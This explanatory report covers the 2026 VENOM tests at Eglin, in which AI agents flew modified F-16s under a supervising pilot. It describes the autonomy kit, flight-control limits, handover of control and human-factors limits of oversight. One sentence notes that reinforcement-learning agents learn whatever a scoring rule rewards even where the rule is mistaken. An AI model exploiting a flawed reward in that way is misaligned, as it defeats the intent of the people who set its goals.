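# The 2026 flight tests of AI-flown F-16s at Eglin: how control, safety and permitted behavior are arranged

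## The 2026 flights at Eglin and the programs behind them

In July 2026 a test pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in a modified F-16 fighter and gave control to artificial intelligence (AI) software aboard the jet. The software flew the aircraft while the pilot monitored it from the cockpit, and the pilot then took back control to land. Aerospace America, which interviewed the program's manager, reported this sequence.

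The F-16, which its pilots call the Viper, is a single-engine fighter that the US Air Force has flown since the late 1970s. The Air Force is converting six F-16s into test aircraft under a program named Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model, or VENOM. Its partner is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funding agency. Each jet receives the VENOM Autonomy Kit, hardware and software that let an AI program command the aircraft. The AI program, called an agent, is separate software that decides how to fly, and DARPA plans to try several agents on the same jets.

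AI had flown an F-16 before the July flights at Eglin, which were new mostly because of the aircraft used. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that an AI-flown F-16 carried Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, through maneuvers at more than 550 miles an hour. That aircraft was the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind, heavily modified two-seat F-16 that flies from Edwards Air Force Base, California. The Eglin jets come from the standard fleet, and DARPA (2026) stresses that engineers automated their flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software.

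### From delivery to the first AI flight

The first three F-16s landed at Eglin on April 1, 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Three F-16s Arrive at Eglin*. The last arrived on April 1, 2025, and a base spokesperson then confirmed the total of six to the magazine for *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight*. *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, by Samuel King Jr., who writes for the Air Force at Eglin, also covers the last arrival and describes three jets in a nearby hangar, still being converted.

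King also relayed a target: a fully modified aircraft might be ready to begin testing within 18 months of the first arrivals, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated as October 2025. Flights began eight months after that, in June 2026, but the program may not have missed the target by that much, because "testing" could have meant ground testing, which had to come before any flight and took months. Shephard's earlier *USAF's F-16 to fly pilotless for first time in 2025* allows a firmer comparison because it reported a plan to fly before the end of that year. The first flight came at least five months later than that plan. (The headline was wrong about "pilotless"; the Air Force has always planned to keep someone in the cockpit.) In their July announcements, DARPA and the Air Force did not mention the earlier dates or give a reason for the difference.

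Before the jets flew, ground crews and engineers checked the engines, equipment, test instruments and general airworthiness. King (2026), in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, dates the first flights to June. These flights tested whether the aircraft still worked properly and safely with the new equipment aboard. King photographed a takeoff on June 26, with a test pilot named Stevens at the controls. (His first name is Ted in King's captions and Tim in the text above them.) In July, the team began flights in which an agent controlled the aircraft. DARPA and the Air Force announced this on July 16, and Stassis reported it in *Military Times* on July 20, working from the Air Force release.

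### Who runs the tests

Two Air Force wings at Eglin divide the work between developmental and operational testing, a distinction made in all military aircraft testing. In developmental testing, engineers and test pilots find out whether a new system works as designed and where its safe limits lie. In operational testing, military crews find out whether the system is useful under conditions like those a front-line unit would meet. For example, a new radar can pass the developmental tests by detecting targets at the promised range, but fail the operational ones because a busy pilot cannot read its display.

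At Eglin, the developmental testers belong to the 40th Flight Test Squadron, part of the 96th Test Wing, and the operational testers belong to the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron, part of the 53rd Wing. Brewer and King, in *F-16s arrive to be modified for autonomous testing*, trace the 53rd Wing's chain of command up through the Air Force Warfare Center in Nevada to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units. This gives the people who would eventually use the technology a place in the program from the start. Lieutenant Colonel Jeremy Castor, who led VENOM's operational testing, told Brewer and King that having both kinds of pilot at one base lets them work together every day.

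VENOM plans to run both kinds of testing at the same time, but King writes that the 40th Flight Test Squadron has done most of the early work. That fits the purpose of the June flights. It also limits what anyone should conclude from the July flights, which belong to the stage when engineers find out whether the equipment works, before the question of whether an AI agent would be useful to a fighter squadron is addressed.

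DARPA pays companies and research groups to work on a defined technical problem, under a program manager who serves for a limited time. Brigadier General James Valpiani was program manager during the July flights and was due to hand over to Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland at the end of the month. The Air Force Research Laboratory, the service's own research organization, provides some continuity. Terry Wilson, from its Autonomy Capability Team, remained deputy program manager through the change.

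### ACE, VENOM and AIR

VENOM and two DARPA programs have different jobs, though press coverage often confuses them. Air Combat Evolution (ACE) came first and focused on dogfighting, which is close-range combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Janes reported that DARPA chose dogfighting as the first challenge to increase military crews' trust in combat autonomy, and that the work was to begin in simulation. ACE put AI agents aboard the X-62A. It also started VENOM, and ACE contractors designed the autonomy kit.

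The VENOM jets now fly for the successor program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which supplies the agents. AIR deals with combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors because they cannot see the opponent, and with several aircraft on each side. In such a fight an agent has to act on partial and possibly false information, since a radar may lose a target or an opponent may jam the radar. DARPA's *AIR* page lists fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and deception as problems that earlier research had avoided.

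DARPA has divided the work between two groups of contractors. One builds fast, accurate simulations of how aircraft and their equipment behave, including how uncertain those predictions are. The other develops algorithms that choose tactics in real time across several aircraft. The two efforts depend on each other, because an agent that trains against a poor simulation of a radar will learn tactics that fail with the real one.

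DARPA intends to move the agents from F-16s to an uncrewed aircraft. Valpiani told Aerospace America that they would go to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, under which the Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies already under contract to provide software for that program: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. In its July announcement, DARPA did not explain how agents from AIR would fit in with these companies' software.

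### Money and contractors

DARPA has invested over $132 million in AIR, according to Aerospace America, which cites budget documents. That figure covers a research program with many parts, not just the July flight, and it may leave out much of the cost of the autonomy kit, since DARPA credits the kit to ACE. VENOM has had its own budget lines, for which the Air Force requested nearly $50 million in fiscal 2024 and just under $17 million in fiscal 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Actual spending may have differed from those requests.

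Some of AIR's contractors are public. The first confirmed team was EpiSci and PhysicsAI, according to Trimble's *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program*. BAE Systems announced a $4 million contract for the first phase in *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat* (2024). Lockheed Martin received $4.6 million, according to Shephard's *Lockheed Martin to work with DARPA on AI effort*, and Systems and Technology Research received $11.3 million, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Is Taking Its AI Fighter Jet Program to the Next Level*. The three known sums total about $20 million, or about 15 percent of the reported total.

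None of this shows whose agent flew in July, and DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors had developed the agents. The contractor list doesn't answer the question either, because a company can work on AIR without building agents. Lockheed Martin's contract, for instance, is partly for making government-supplied simulation models run faster and behave more like real military systems.

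### What an agent is and how it learns

An AI agent of this kind is a control program. Many times a second, it takes in data like the position, speed and heading of its own aircraft and others nearby, then issues a command, such as to roll left, pull the nose up or add thrust. The aircraft's response changes the data for the next cycle. In older autopilots, engineers write the rules that turn data into commands. A learned agent instead uses a large mathematical function, usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are set during training.

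Such agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. In a simulator, the agent flies one of two aircraft, at first with nearly random commands, until one side wins, an aircraft crashes or time runs out. The developers write a scoring rule, which might add points for getting behind the opponent and subtract points for dropping below a minimum altitude. The training program then slightly adjusts the agent's internal numbers so that commands that led to high scores become more likely in similar situations. After a very large number of rounds, the agent may fly well, possibly in ways nobody planned. It learns to do whatever the scoring rule rewards, even where the rule is mistaken. A simulator suits this work because crashes do no damage and the fights can run much faster than real time.

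Applying this description to the VENOM agents involves some guesswork. The Air Force has confirmed that it runs the agents in simulation. King reported that these runs began in 2024, faster than real time, with one-on-one fights and later fights among more aircraft, both within and beyond visual range. Major Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron told him that the team could run one scenario 1,000 times, study how the agent's decisions varied, and recommend changes to the developers. McMullen also spoke of training the software "to learn complex air combat tactics", which sounds like reinforcement learning, but he did not name the method. DARPA says only that AIR combines a mixture of algorithmic approaches with feedback from human experts.

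The agents probably do not keep learning during a flight, though this is also unclear. Brewer and King describe operators giving feedback to the developers in simulation and after flights, which suggests that people revise the software on the ground. This matters for safety because a pilot monitoring a fixed program at least knows that engineers tested that same program beforehand.

### What the announcements leave out

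DARPA and the Air Force did not publish the exact date of the first AI flight, the number of sorties (single flights by one aircraft), the time flown under AI control, or how many of the six jets have flown with an agent. The announcements show that the AI flight took place between July 1 and July 16. King refers to "modified F-16s" when he describes the June flights, so more than one jet had probably flown by then, but DARPA mentions only a single aircraft under AI control. Aerospace America describes one first autonomous flight, while Highland refers to "these flights".

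King calls the July testing successful, and there is no reason to doubt him, but "successful" could describe five minutes of level flight or twenty hours of hard maneuvering. Without the missing figures for hours flown and how often a pilot had to step in, nobody outside the program can work out how often something goes wrong.

Some press accounts go beyond the official texts. Svan writes in *Stars and Stripes* that, according to the two agencies, AI operated the jet "for the majority of the flight". That may be true, and she may have heard it from an official, but it appears in neither announcement. She also writes as if all six jets flew in June, but King gives no number. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) captions King's photographs as the "maiden flight". King's own caption describes the takeoff only as part of a test flight on June 26,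 so a VENOM jet flew that day, but not necessarily for the first time.

*After Surviving a Dogfight in a Test Aircraft*, published in The Debrief, makes more serious errors. It calls the autonomy kit the AI pilot and says the same software had flown the X-62A in a dogfight just months earlier. DARPA describes the kit as an interface and does not say the July agent is the same as any earlier one. The dogfight was public knowledge by April 2024, more than two years before the July flights. The article therefore credits the Eglin agent with dogfighting experience that no one has shown it to have.

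The Air Force has published the June 26 takeoff picture with two captions. King's article *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, as it appears on the Wright-Patterson base website, places the picture in "autonomous systems testing" in June. But the same article dates the first agent-controlled flights to July, so the picture most likely shows a check flight with a human flying.

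Later coverage mostly describes plans. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, published in August, Highland described the next stage as a gradual move from single-aircraft flights to several jets flying together, over the next year or more. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* also describes combat beyond visual range as a future step. Also in August, Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that an AI-flown F-16 had used infrared sensor data to maneuver into position against a T-38 jet, but that aircraft was the X-62A rather than a VENOM jet. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no clear report of further VENOM flights, a delay or an accident. Further flights may have gone unreported, since the Air Force did not announce the June flights until mid-July.

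## How the autonomy kit lets software fly a standard F-16

A standard F-16 already has a computer between the pilot and the control surfaces, the moving panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. In older fighters, rods and cables connected the stick to the surfaces or to the hydraulics that moved them. The F-16's stick instead sends an electrical signal to the flight control computer, which calculates how far each surface should move. This arrangement, called fly-by-wire, made the autonomy kit easier to build because software can also produce electrical signals.

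The jet needs this computer even when a human is flying. Its designers made the jet slightly unstable at subsonic speeds, which helps it turn quickly, but a small upward movement of the nose then tends to grow. The computer corrects such movements many times a second, faster than any pilot could.

The pilot therefore requests a result, and the computer moves the control surfaces to produce it. The stick barely moves, and sensors in it measure how hard the pilot presses. The pilot pulls back to request a certain load, in g (multiples of normal gravity), and the computer adjusts the tail surfaces until the jet's instruments measure that load. The pilot presses sideways to request a rate of roll.

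### The limits built into every F-16

The same computer limits what the pilot's commands can do, mainly by capping load and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The Air Force's F-16 fact sheet gives the maximum load as 9 g with full internal fuel tanks. If the angle of attack grows too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the jet may go out of control. F-16 flight manuals put the limit at about 25 degrees for a lightly loaded jet, and at roughly 16 to 18 degrees when the pilot has set a switch for heavy external loads. Above about 15 degrees, the computer also allows progressively less than 9 g, however hard the pilot pulls. The Air Force has not said whether the VENOM jets use the same limits.

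An agent whose commands go through this computer gets the same protection, but the limiter doesn't account for the ground or other aircraft. It also permits 9 g, which can make a pilot pass out, and a pilot who is only monitoring may not have braced for the turn. At very low speeds the limiter can fail because too little air is moving over the tail for the tail to hold the nose down.

### One command, from sensor to control surface

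Suppose an agent has to make a hard, level left turn at 400 knots and 6 g. The jet must bank about 80 degrees, and its nose will then swing around at about 16 degrees a second. The command would probably travel like this:

1. Sensors measure the jet's speed, height and attitude, and perhaps the position of another aircraft. DARPA (2026) confirms that the program automated the F-16's sensors as well as its flight controls, but does not list the sensors.
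2. The agent calculates a command, such as a roll to the left followed by a 6 g pull. Aerospace America describes the AI software as "onboard", so the calculation takes place in the jet rather than on the ground. The form of the command is a guess.
3. The autonomy kit passes the command to the aircraft. DARPA documents this link, describing an interface with both the flight controls and the mission systems, a term that covers equipment such as radar.
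4. The flight control computer turns the request into surface movements and applies its limits. The Aviationist reports that this computer handles the surfaces, but the Air Force and DARPA have not said so directly.
5. Hydraulic actuators move the surfaces, as on any F-16, while an added auto-throttle adjusts the engine. King documents the auto-throttle.
6. The jet turns, the sensors measure the change, and the agent calculates its next command.

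The Aviationist is very likely right that the kit works through the flight control computer. A kit that moved the control surfaces directly would have to stabilize an unstable jet itself and would lose the computer's built-in limits. Leaving the jet's software unchanged but bypassing its most important part would also make little sense.

It is less clear how the kit's signals reach the computer. The kit might imitate the electrical signals from the stick, or it might use the same route as the F-16's ordinary autopilot. The computer already accepts autopilot commands to hold a height or heading, although these call for much gentler maneuvers than a dogfight does. An Air Force photograph published by Aerospace Testing International shows an engineer, Chris Kiser, modifying an F-16's wiring for VENOM, which would fit either method.

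### What an agent can command and sense

DARPA and the Air Force have not published the set of commands an agent may send, so it is hard to tell how much of the flying the agent did in July. An agent might command a turn west and a climb to 20,000 feet, leaving other software to carry out the maneuver, much as an airliner's autopilot does. Or it might specify g-load, roll rate and engine power, as a pilot does with the stick and throttle. Close combat practically requires this finer control because the best turn changes from moment to moment. Basic test flights could have used either kind of command.

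The rate at which an agent sends commands is also unpublished. At 500 knots a jet covers about 257 meters a second, so it would fly about 26 meters between commands if the agent sent ten a second. If the agent sent only one a second, the jet could fly up to about 257 meters before the agent could react to a nearby opponent's sudden turn.

Lieutenant Colonel Robert Waller, then commander of the 40th Flight Test Squadron, described plans for a testbed with radar, advanced electronic warfare equipment and the ability to integrate weapons in Popular Science's *With VENOM, the Air Force aims to test autonomy on combat F-16s*. The Air Force had not yet chosen the jets, and Waller said the most advanced radar or electronic warfare equipment would have to go on an F-16C, the single-seat model. The Aviationist identifies all six VENOM jets as F-16Cs, so the Air Force may have chosen them for that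 reason.

Valpiani later told Aerospace America that the agents in the whole series of tests ahead must work with "exactly the same sensors" as the operational fleet. An agent needs only its own jet's speed, height and attitude to hold a steady turn, and nobody has said whether the July agent used the radar.

### Why the kit needed an auto-throttle

On a standard F-16, the pilot sets engine power by moving a lever with the left hand, and the flight control computer does not control it. Software connected only to that computer could steer the jet but not control its thrust, so the Air Force added the auto-throttle.

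In combat this would be a serious handicap. At a given height and angle of attack, a wing's lift grows with the square of speed, so a jet that can just reach 9 g at 450 knots can reach only 4 g at 300. Hard turns also create a lot of drag, which slows the jet, and unless the engine makes up the lost speed, it can't turn as hard the next time. The test pilot could have worked the throttle while the agent steered, but then nobody could have told whether the agent was responsible for the result.

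The Air Force has not explained how the auto-throttle works. It might move the lever with a motor, as on many airliners, or send signals to the engine's control unit while the lever stays still. A moving lever would let the pilot see at once what the agent was doing with the engine.

### What stayed unchanged

DARPA says the team automated the F-16 "without changing the jet's core software" but does not define "core". Some software must be new, since King lists software among the modifications. Most likely, the flight control computer and the main mission computers still run the same programs as in other F-16s, and the new code runs on added equipment. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) refers to "unchanged core avionics", a broader claim because avionics includes electronic equipment as well as software. DARPA and the Air Force have not made that claim, and the Air Force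 has at least altered some of the wiring.

Small Wars Journal argues that this design keeps certification timelines short, and Svan (2026) and Valpiani both link it to faster development. This is reasonable because a change to flight control software can disrupt seemingly unrelated functions, so engineers have to repeat many old tests before anyone flies with the new version. If the software stays the same, years of results from other F-16s still apply.

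The kit could also save time when engineers switch to a new agent. If every agent has to use the same kit, and the jet blocks dangerous commands from any of them, engineers can test that protection thoroughly once without repeating all the work for each agent. This is probably the larger benefit for DARPA, which wants to try several agents. But it comes from having a fixed connection between agent and aircraft, which DARPA could have built even if it had rewritten the jet's core software. The X-62A has also flown different agents, using its own special systems for the purpose.

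In February 2022, DARPA invited companies to adapt full-size F-16s in a similar way for its earlier ACE program. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), it wanted "safety-sandboxed" aircraft. In computing, a sandbox limits the damage a faulty program can do. The winning company was to modify two F-16Ds, the two-seat model, to accept algorithms that other contractors had already written. DARPA's notice, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022), also included options for more aircraft hardware and for connecting the software to mission systems, partly to serve "a wider range of autonomy development needs".

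Defense Daily reported that Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, won the resulting contract, which was worth $11.7 million before options and was expected to be completed in December 2023. The VENOM kit may have grown out of this work, though DARPA credits the kit to several ACE contractors without naming them, and the contract was for two-seat jets.

### Testing the claim of faster development

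The published schedule shows little sign of time saved. Aerospace America reports that the kit took just over three years to develop and implement. According to King, ground testers also had to verify that the kit worked before the June check flights.

This is to be expected because the kit is new equipment and can fail in new ways. It might send a wrong signal or keep repeating an old one after the agent has stopped, or the auto-throttle might stick. Most of the work of ruling out such faults is done for the first installation, so the first flight date is a poor measure of the design. Better measures would be how long the team takes to put a second agent on the same jet and how many tests it repeats, but DARPA has published neither.

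The old test results also come from jets flown mostly by humans, so they may not cover how an agent flies. An agent may use the controls in ways no human would, such as reversing a full roll command several times a second. Each command could be within the limits while the sequence still caused trouble. A related problem occurred with a human pilot in August 1993, when a Swedish Gripen, another fly-by-wire fighter, crashed during a display over Stockholm. The pilot's large, rapid stick movements had called for the control surfaces to move faster than they could. The manufacturer had known this could happen but had thought it very unlikely. So even if the F-16's flight control software is unchanged, engineers need to test how it responds to the commands that agents actually send.

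Leaving the F-16's own software unchanged has another advantage, which Valpiani emphasizes: the agents fly a jet that behaves like those in front-line squadrons. This matters more for sensors and communications than for handling, because DARPA intends to move the agents to uncrewed aircraft that will handle differently from an F-16.

### The kit, the agent and the target drone

The kit and the agent can fail separately, so it matters that The Debrief treated them as one thing. A good kit will carry out an agent's bad decision if the decision breaks no limit, and a skilled agent will fly badly if the kit delays its commands. The July flights are useful evidence about the kit, which every later agent will use, but their evidence about agents covers only the agent or agents that flew.

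The Air Force's own wording makes it easy to confuse the software with the kit. King's 2025 article first uses "the autonomy" to mean the software that learns combat tactics. Elsewhere, the term refers to something that receives commands and must stay within the flight envelope whatever those commands are, which sounds more like the kit, or the kit and aircraft together.

A VENOM jet is also different from a QF-16, a retired F-16 that Boeing has converted into a target for missile tests. QF-16s can fly with nobody aboard. On the first such flight, in September 2013, two Air Force pilots controlled the jet from a ground station at Tyndall Air Force Base, Florida, as it took off, flew faster than sound and landed. So engineers had found a way to send outside commands to an F-16's flight controls and engine more than a decade before the VENOM flights.

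DARPA calls the VENOM interface "novel" without saying what is new about it. The new part is most likely the connection to mission systems, since a target drone does not need to choose tactics from its own radar data. In a VENOM jet, the agent aboard makes the flying decisions, and a test pilot can take over with a cockpit switch. The Air Force plans to keep a pilot aboard, and the jet probably could not complete a flight without one, since neither the Air Force nor DARPA has described any equipment for automatic landing or control from the ground.

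## How control passes between the test pilot and the AI agent

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system by its relation to the "loop", the repeating cycle in which a controller measures what is happening, chooses an action and carries it out. Hobbs and Li (2023) distinguish three roles in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. With a human in the loop, the software proposes each action and a person must approve it, which suits slow decisions such as planning a route. With a human on the loop, the software acts independently while a person monitors and guides it. With a human out of the loop, the software acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions.

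Suppose the software calculates that the jet should turn away from a missile. With the pilot in the loop, the software would display the proposed turn and wait for the pilot to press a button. With the pilot on the loop, the jet would start turning at once and the pilot could stop it. With the pilot out of the loop, the jet would turn without supervision.

In VENOM, the pilot is "on the loop", which means supervising the AI agent without approving each command. Commands arrive several times a second, too fast for a pilot to approve. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron when the first jets arrived in 2024, said the pilot would "maintain the ability to start and stop specific algorithms", according to The Aviationist. He added that the jet would never fly without a human component, which rules out an empty cockpit.

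The label "on the loop" covers both a VENOM pilot and someone watching a drone on a screen over a delayed radio link, though their situations are very different. The VENOM pilot feels the jet move, sees outside and has a stick within reach, but also has to endure whatever maneuver the agent flies.

### The first AI flight, step by step

In the sequence that Aerospace America reported for July, the pilot flew the parts of the flight closest to the ground, including a manual takeoff, as on any F-16 flight. King describes a "solo" test pilot taxiing out in a VENOM jet, so the pilot probably had no second crew member to share the work.

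Before giving control to the agent, the pilot presumably checked that the jet was flying steadily and that the autonomy kit was ready, because an agent that starts from an awkward position may respond abruptly. DARPA and the Air Force have not published the handover procedure.

King writes that VENOM pilots monitor the agents and make sure that each flight meets its test objectives. These two jobs can conflict while the agent is flying. If the jet starts to drift from the planned maneuver, a cautious pilot will take over early, but the engineers may want to see whether the agent corrects itself.

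Finally, the pilot retook control and landed. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an emergency prompted the pilot to do so. The accounts don't specify the altitude of the handovers, the time between them, or whether control changed hands more than once.

Retaking control takes some care even when nothing is wrong. If the agent is holding a 4 g turn and the pilot flips the switch without pulling on the stick, the turn would suddenly widen, because an F-16's flight control computer normally commands about 1 g when there is no force on the stick. To avoid a jolt, either the pilot must already be pulling by about the right amount or the software must blend the agent's command into the pilot's.

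### What the switch changes

DARPA says a pilot can toggle between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". "Control" could mean moving the controls, choosing the maneuver or being responsible for the flight, and the switch does not necessarily transfer all three.

It certainly changes whose commands reach the jet: the pilot's before the flip, and the agent's afterward.

People may still choose the maneuvers that the agent flies. If the test plan calls for a level turn at 4 g, engineers chose that turn before takeoff and the agent only has to fly it. In a mock dogfight, the agent would have far more freedom because it would choose its own turns, though the pilot would flip the same switch in both cases.

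Gagnon's phrase "specific algorithms" could also mean that a pilot can stop the software that chooses tactics while simpler software keeps the jet level. The agent would then no longer choose maneuvers, but the pilot would not be flying the jet manually. The 2026 announcements mention only human control and AI control, so it is unclear whether the finished kit has such a setting.

Humans remain responsible when the AI agent has control. Hobbs and Li describe an autonomous system as one to which a human gives "delegated and bounded authority", and a person who delegates a task is still responsible for that decision. Air Force flying rules make the pilot in command responsible for conducting a flight safely, and the Air Force has announced no exception for VENOM. The engineers and commanders who approved the test share the responsibility, particularly if the agent does something the pilot had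 no time to stop.

### What is unpublished about taking control back

The location of the switch matters because a pilot's arm weighs six times as much in a 6 g turn, which makes reaching harder. On a standard F-16, the pilot can interrupt the ordinary autopilot by squeezing a paddle on the stick, without letting go of it. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has said whether the VENOM pilot has a similar control, or whether pressing hard on the stick also disengages the agent.

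It is not obvious whether force on the stick should disengage the agent. If it does, a frightened pilot can take over by instinct, but a hand thrown against the stick in a hard turn might also disengage the agent by accident. Carmakers face a related choice with steering. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving simulator experiment that compared traded control, in which either the person or the software steers, with shared control, in which both act on the steering wheel and the driver feels the software's guidance through it. DARPA's description of the switch sounds like traded control. Shared control would be hard on an F-16 because the stick barely moves, so the pilot couldn't feel much through it.

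If the added auto-throttle changes engine power without moving the throttle lever, the pilot could take over with the lever near idle and the engine near full power. Engineers then have to choose whether the engine should jump to the lever's setting or stay at its current power until the pilot moves the lever to match.

It is also unclear what happens if the kit fails. If its signals stopped completely, the flight control computer might respond as if there were no force on the stick, and the pilot would have to notice that neither the pilot nor the AI agent was flying the jet. In level flight the jet would carry on much as before, but in an 80-degree bank it would stay banked with too little lift to hold it up, and would drop roughly 330 feet in the first five seconds.

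Not knowing whether the pilot or the agent is flying is a form of mode confusion, in which an operator acts on a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. A pilot might wait for the agent to pull up after it has disengaged, or push on the stick while the agent is still in control. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes one remedy that the company SoarTech tried in a virtual-reality cockpit for AI dogfighting. A helmet display showed the current mode with an orange or green marker that stayed visible wherever the pilot looked. The VENOM cockpit probably has some kind of mode indicator, but no description of it is public.

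Another remedy is for the autopilot to get the pilot's acknowledgment before it disconnects. Eric Geiselman and his colleagues proposed this because autopilots that disconnect first and warn afterward can surprise a busy crew, according to AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign*. For VENOM, this would help if an agent that was working properly reached the limit of what it could handle, but it would be dangerous if the agent were sending wild commands, because those would continue until the pilot responded.

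### A late takeover in a dive

A jet in a dive can lose hundreds of feet of altitude before the pilot takes over. Suppose an agent wrongly puts the jet into a 30-degree dive at 450 knots, or about 760 feet a second. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, so the jet descends at half that speed and loses about 380 feet for each second of delay. The pilot then takes over and pulls out at 5 g, the same pull that Hobbs and Li describe for the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which rolls the wings level before pulling.

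The height lost is:

height = V × sin(γ) × t + V² × (1 − cos(γ)) ÷ (g × (n − 1))

Here V is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the delay in seconds, g the acceleration of gravity (32.2 feet per second squared) and n the load in the pull-out. The first term is the height lost during the delay, and the second is the height lost while the jet's path curves back to level. The formula uses n − 1 because about 1 g of the pull only offsets gravity, leaving 4 g to bend the path upward.

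With a two-second delay, the jet loses 760 feet before the pull-out and about 600 feet during it. Varying the delay gives these totals:

| Delay | Lost before the pull-out | Lost in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 feet | 600 feet |
| 1 second | 380 feet | 980 feet |
| 2 seconds | 760 feet | 1,360 feet |
| 3 seconds | 1,140 feet | 1,740 feet |
| 5 seconds | 1,900 feet | 2,500 feet |

Skilled flying can't make up for much delay in taking control. Pulling 7 g instead of 5 would cut the height lost in the pull-out from about 600 feet to about 400, but taking control half a second sooner would save almost as much height.

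The formula assumes that the speed stays constant, the wings are already level and the full 5 g arrives instantly. A real jet needs time to build up load, and more time to roll upright if it is banked, so it would usually lose more height than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that the dive doesn't steepen while the pilot hesitates. At 45 degrees, the jet would lose about 540 feet a second and then need about 1,300 feet to pull out, so with a two-second delay it would lose nearly 2,400 feet in total.

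A pilot has more time to pull out of a dive that starts higher. In the original 30-degree dive, a pilot who starts 3,000 feet above the ground has about six seconds before even a perfect pull-out comes too late, compared with about 25 seconds from 10,000 feet. The minimum height for VENOM's AI flights is therefore one of the most useful safety figures the Air Force could publish, but it has not released that figure.

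### The argument that a pilot aboard makes the test safe

DARPA says the switch "ensures a safe, reliable environment" for experiments. This relies on the familiar idea that a test is safe if a pilot is aboard to take over. For that to work in an emergency, four things have to be true:

1. The pilot notices that something is wrong.
2. The pilot understands the problem well enough to see that taking over will help.
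3. The pilot decides while there is still time to recover.
4. The pilot is physically able to take control and fly the recovery.

Even if each of these four conditions held in 95 of 100 emergencies, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 81. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for VENOM.

### Noticing a fault

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people are poor backups for machines. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about industrial control rooms, argued that automation often leaves people with the jobs they do worst. Citing earlier studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She also warned that people stop monitoring a system properly when it has worked well for a long time.

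The half-hour limit probably matters little for VENOM, since fighter test flights are short and busy. The warning about long success matters more, because any test pilot will watch the agent closely on a first flight but will find this harder by the fiftieth uneventful one.

Giving the pilot less to do may also slow reactions. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) compares fully automated flight with flight with automatic thrust off. Pilots reacted significantly faster with it off, and their brain activity suggested greater concentration and less drowsiness. VENOM instead adds an auto-throttle. But a calm cruise is very different from a fighter test, so the result is only a reason to measure the effect at Eglin.

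### Understanding an unfamiliar maneuver

A pilot who sees the jet roll sharply still has to judge whether the agent has made a mistake. Bainbridge pointed out that a person is badly placed to check a computer that was given a job because it does the job better. In her view, people can only ask whether the computer's decisions look acceptable overall. This is a problem with agents that learn by trial and error, because they may find effective maneuvers that no pilot would try. For the first second, the pilot might be unable to tell such a maneuver from a faulty one.

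Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a damaged control surface makes the jet roll slowly to the right. An agent might keep correcting to the left, so the jet flies straight and the pilot sees nothing unusual until the agent can correct no further. The pilot then takes over a jet that immediately rolls right. Bainbridge called this camouflage and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

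Background knowledge also takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, and that someone who has to act at once acts on minimal information. A VENOM pilot starts with an advantage, having just flown the jet to the test area. But while the AI is flying, the pilot no longer learns about the jet by commanding it and feeling the response.

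Showing pilots more information in the cockpit could help, within limits. SoarTech's display showed the AI's estimate of whether it was winning or losing the fight, which pilots found useful. Taylor also reported that the software updated this estimate several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a rate people could follow.

### Deciding in time

The best recent data on how takeovers unfold outside the laboratory come from cars. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads. They excluded takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and stops, which left 6,206.

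In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of the cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

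This shows that danger can keep growing after a person has taken control. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have had time to work. In the dive example, the aircraft drops about 460 feet in 1.2 seconds.

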